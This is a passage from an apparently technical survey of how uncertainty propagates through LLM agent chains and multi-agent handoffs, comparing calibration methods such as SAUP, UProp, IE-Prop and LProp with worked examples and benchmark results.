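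Multiplying step confidences makes overconfidence worse. If an agent claims 95% confidence at each of five steps but is right only 85% of the time, multiplying gives a 77% chance that all five are right, when the real chance is about 44%. In a test with chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where the errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence accounted for about ten times as much of the chain's error as the correlation did.

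Correlation between steps mattered more in the household tasks, where each action depends on the last. Multiplying the separate success rates of the first 20 steps would predict that 49% of Qwen's runs completed them without an error, but 62% did. It therefore seems best to correct the individual figures first when a chain is short, but correlation between steps also matters when it is long.

### What to send with a result

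The way an agent expresses doubt limits what the next agent can do with that doubt. Here are five ways to pass on the first subagent's doubt about the cold supplement.

| Carrier | Example message | What it loses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "The supplement possibly shortened the colds." | The reason for the doubt, and how likely the claim is beyond a rough idea | A word or two |
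| Single number | "The supplement shortened the colds: 40%." | The reason for the doubt, and the other explanations | Almost no text, but someone has to check its calibration |
| Structured record | "Claim: the supplement shortened the colds. Confidence: 40%. Evidence: one trial of 60 nurses, no placebo group. Checked: product name and results, against the paper. Not checked: other trials." | Any doubt that has no field on the form | More text at every handoff, and a form that all the agents use |
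| Live alternatives | "Why the colds were shorter: the supplement, 40%; nurses expected to recover faster and reported that they did, 35%; chance, 25%." | The evidence for each explanation, and any explanation that nobody thought of | More text, and a probability for each option |
| Internal model state | None that a person can read, since it is a long list of numbers from inside the model | Anything the receiver hasn't learned to use | Access to the model's internals, and a receiver trained to use them |

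A list of alternatives lets the receiver revise its view when new evidence arrives. Suppose the orchestrator learns that laboratory tests confirmed when each cold ended, which rules out wishful reporting. If the tests fit the other two explanations equally well, the supplement's share rises to 40 ÷ (40 + 25) ≈ 62%. If the orchestrator had received only "40%", it would know the figure needed revising but couldn't calculate the new one.

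The fields of a structured record matter because an agent can pass on a number without saying what it describes. Xia and colleagues propose tracking five things alongside any signal of uncertainty: what it is about, what kind of decision it should guide, where the system keeps it, whose doubt it expresses and who acts on it. In the example, the 40% is about what caused the shorter colds, it expresses the subagent's doubt, and the orchestrator should use it to decide whether to look for more trials. A long record adds work because agents have to fill in and read every field. A sensible compromise is a short record for each important claim, plus the alternatives when the choice was close.

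### Do internal states carry more?

Shi and colleagues compared four of these handoffs in the experiment described earlier, in which a trained program predicted whether Qwen-1.5B's 20 answers to a question varied widely.

| What the program received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
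| Answer and part of the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The internal state was clearly the best predictor, and the written description came second. But the experiment used only one very small model and one set of questions.

The test shows that the researchers' particular score was a poor one, not that any single number must lose so much. They had labelled the questions by calculating one number, the entropy of the 20 answers, and applying a cut-off, so a message containing that number would have let the program predict every label. The advantage of the internal state is that it comes from a single run, while the entropy needs 20.

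An internal state is hard to pass between different companies' models. Many commercial models are available only through interfaces that return text, sometimes with word probabilities, so an outside developer can't extract the state. Even if a developer could extract it, the state is a list of numbers that has meaning only within the model that produced it. Another model may use lists of a different length, and even if the lengths match, the same position can represent something else. The receiving model would need a translation learned from examples, which might have to be relearned if either model changed.

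People can't inspect internal states either. A pharmacist who reads "no placebo group" can check the trial and disagree, but can do nothing with thousands of unlabelled numbers. Shi and colleagues suggest also sending a readable summary when people need to check the work. That would help, but the summary may not describe the same doubt that the receiving model picks up from the numbers. For now, passing internal states looks practical mainly where one organisation runs the same open-weight model for every agent.

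### Weighting the steps: SAUP

One of the first methods designed for agents was SAUP, which Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, tested on single agents that answer questions with the help of web searches. It combines the uncertainty of all the steps instead of using only the last:

U = √(((W₁U₁)² + … + (W_N U_N)²) ÷ N)

Here Uᵢ is the uncertainty at step i, calculated from the probabilities the model gave its words. Wᵢ is a weight that should be larger when the agent seems to have gone off course. It is based on two distances measured with a small language model: how far the agent's work has drifted from the question, and how poorly its latest search result fits what it was trying to do. The weight can be the sum of these distances. In the preferred version, a statistical model trained on labelled runs uses the distances to judge whether the agent is on track, somewhat off or far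 off.

Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The last step looks safe on its own, but the formula gives the whole run a score of 0.37 with equal weights of 1, and 0.70 if the second step's weight is doubled. These scores can rank runs by risk, but they aren't probabilities, so 0.37 doesn't mean a 37% chance of error.

Zhao and colleagues report AUROC improvements of up to 20% over earlier methods, using Llama 3 and GPT-4o. The preferred version of their method needs labelled examples from the same kind of task, which a new system may not have.

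### Separating new doubt from inherited doubt: UProp

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, use information theory to separate the doubt that arises at a step from the doubt that earlier steps passed on. For two decisions, y₁ and then y₂, the split is:

H(y₂) = H(y₂ | y₁) + I(y₂; y₁)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the second decision, measured as entropy. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the first decision is fixed. The second term, called mutual information, is how much the second decision depends on the first.

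Suppose one agent chose product A over product B at 51% to 49%, and the next agent looks up the price. The price is certain once the product code is fixed, so the second agent adds no uncertainty. But if the whole job ran many times, it would return A's price about half the time and B's price the other half. The final answer therefore has about 1 bit of uncertainty, all from the first agent's choice.

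Calculating this exactly would mean exploring every possible path, and the number of paths explodes as steps are added. UProp samples instead:

1. At each step, the model proposes several possible decisions.
2. The system picks one at random, according to the model's probabilities, and continues from there until the task ends.
3. It repeats the whole process to get several complete runs.
4. For each step, it adds the spread of the current options to an estimate of the doubt inherited from earlier steps. The estimate is larger when the rejected options at those steps differed more from the chosen one.
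5. It adjusts for length, because longer runs would otherwise always look more uncertain.

Duan and colleagues report AUROC gains of 2.3% to 11% over methods that treat each step separately. They tested models including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3 on tasks such as answering questions and operating a computer through its command line.

The shortcut in the fourth step assumes that similar decisions have similar consequences. That is reasonable for two phrasings of a web search, but less so for two product codes that differ by one digit. Some runs also can't be repeated safely. For example, running an agent that places orders five times to measure its confidence could place the same order five times.

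### Following the links between steps

An agent's tenth step may depend on its second step but not on its ninth. *RUPA*, the method in *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), therefore represents a run as a graph. The nodes are instructions, reasoning steps, tool calls and results. Arrows of seven types show how one node depends on another. RUPA passes uncertainty along the arrows, then combines it with the uncertainty of the current step. In the supplement example, doubt about the product code would reach the recommendation through an arrow even if ten unrelated searches came between them.

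Lin and colleagues also describe a method by Donaldson and colleagues that uses a graph to estimate the chance that each stage of a search system went wrong. It uses signals from the planning, checking and writing stages, such as disagreement between repeated answers. A developer can then recheck the stage most likely to have failed instead of rerunning everything.

### Whether the receiver caught the mistake: IE-Prop

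In the PropUQ-MAS formula described earlier, a riskier sender can never make the receiver look safer. Yet a receiver sometimes catches the sender's mistake, and sometimes it spoils a correct answer. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a method called IE-Prop that allows for both. It works on the record of a finished run:

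1. Estimate each agent's own risk from a signal such as its stated uncertainty.
2. For each handoff, give a trained network the task, the two agents' roles and both messages.
3. The network returns two adjustments to the receiver's risk. One, δ₀, applies if the sender was right, and the other, δ₁, applies if it was wrong.
4. Average the two according to the sender's risk s, and add the result to the receiver's own score b.
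5. Convert the total to a probability r, and use r as the sender's risk at the next handoff.

The formula for one sender is:

r = σ(b + (1 − s) × δ₀ + s × δ₁), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

As an invented example, suppose b = −1, which alone gives a risk of 27%. If the receiver clearly copied the product code, the network might return δ₀ = −1 and δ₁ = 2. The receiver's risk is then 14% if the sender's risk was 5%, and 37% if it was 49%. If the receiver's message shows that it checked the code against the paper, δ₁ might instead be −0.5. The receiver's risk is then only 15%, even if the sender's was 49%.

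Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on teams of four agents, built from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Some teams worked in a line, some let each agent see all the earlier messages, and some had a final agent summarise the work of independent specialists. On average, IE-Prop's AUROC for the final answer was about 0.05 higher than that of an estimate based only on the final agent's text and uncertainty. For teams in a line, using the risk accumulated over all the earlier handoffs, rather than just the sender's own risk, raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655.

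IE-Prop's advantage over PropUQ-MAS is less clear-cut. In the published results for maths and medical questions, IE-Prop scored higher in 33 of 36 comparisons with the two smaller models, but in only 9 of 18 with the largest. Its advantage may therefore not hold up as well in the much larger models that companies use. IE-Prop also needs labelled runs for training, and it can't warn a receiver in advance because it needs the receiver's message as input.

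### Revising the answer: LProp

These methods produce a risk score but leave the answer alone. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, most of whom also worked on the confidence laundering paper, developed a method that changes the answer when new evidence arrives. The sender passes on a list of candidate answers. Each has a probability and a compressed piece of the model's internal state, which holds information about that candidate. The receiver then updates the probabilities:

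new weight of candidate i = ((1 − α) × inherited probability + α × probability from the new evidence) × exp(ρᵢ)

The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. A trained network computes α, which controls how much the new evidence counts, and ρᵢ, which raises or lowers a particular candidate's weight based on how its internal information compares with the evidence. In some versions α is 0, and the evidence affects the weights only through ρ.

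Suppose the receiver inherits 51% confidence in product A and 49% in product B, then finds a press release that, taken alone, gives B an 80% probability. If α is 0.5 and both ρ values are 0, A falls to 35.5% and B rises to 64.5%, so the answer changes from A to B.

The researchers turned four sets of questions into handoffs and tested LProp on them with Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The sender saw private evidence, and the receiver got the sender's message and then further public evidence. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set, averaging 0.75 against 0.56 for UProp, 0.53 for SAUP and 0.54 for AUQ. AUQ keeps written explanations of doubt and asks the model to reflect on them. LProp also gave the best answers in every combination, and used 71% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process) than UProp and 61% fewer than AUQ.

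SAUP and UProp did little better than guessing here, although their own papers reported gains. The test may have put them at a disadvantage, since both were designed for longer agent runs and LProp had learned from labelled examples of each question set. The AUROC figures were also calculated on different answers, because LProp had revised its answers.

In a further test on Qwen3 8B, the researchers replaced LProp's internal information with either probabilities alone or a written summary of up to 128 tokens. With either replacement, the receiver corrected fewer of the sender's errors on all four question sets. This test supports internal carriers more directly than the earlier experiment on scattered answers did, because it measured whether answers were right or wrong.

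LProp fixes the candidate answers after the first message, so the receiver can't add one that the sender didn't include. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and developers may have to retrain its components for each new model.

### Teams of agents, or only questions?

| Method | Who did the task | Tasks in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SAUP | One agent | Questions, with web search |
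| UProp | One agent | Questions, with Wikipedia; command-line tasks |
| Agents' own forecasts | One agent | Questions, with search; simulated household tasks |
| LProp | A sender and a receiver | Questions rearranged as handoffs |
| PropUQ-MAS | Teams of four agents | Maths, medical and programming questions |
| IE-Prop | Teams of four agents | Maths, medical and web-based questions |

Of the six methods, only PropUQ-MAS and IE-Prop have been tested on actual teams of agents, and those teams answered test questions in fixed arrangements. None of these tests had an orchestrator that decides which subagents to start, compresses its own record several times and writes a long report from their results. Such a report contains dozens of claims, each with its own level of uncertainty, but all six methods give one score or a short list of candidates for a single answer or task.

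Lin and colleagues left SAUP, UProp and the other specialised methods out of their evaluation because those methods need repeated runs, trained weights or extra measurements that the evaluation's records lacked. Nobody has therefore shown that the methods would beat a simple count of steps on a long task. That comparison would be easy to add, since any system that logs its agents' actions already has the count.
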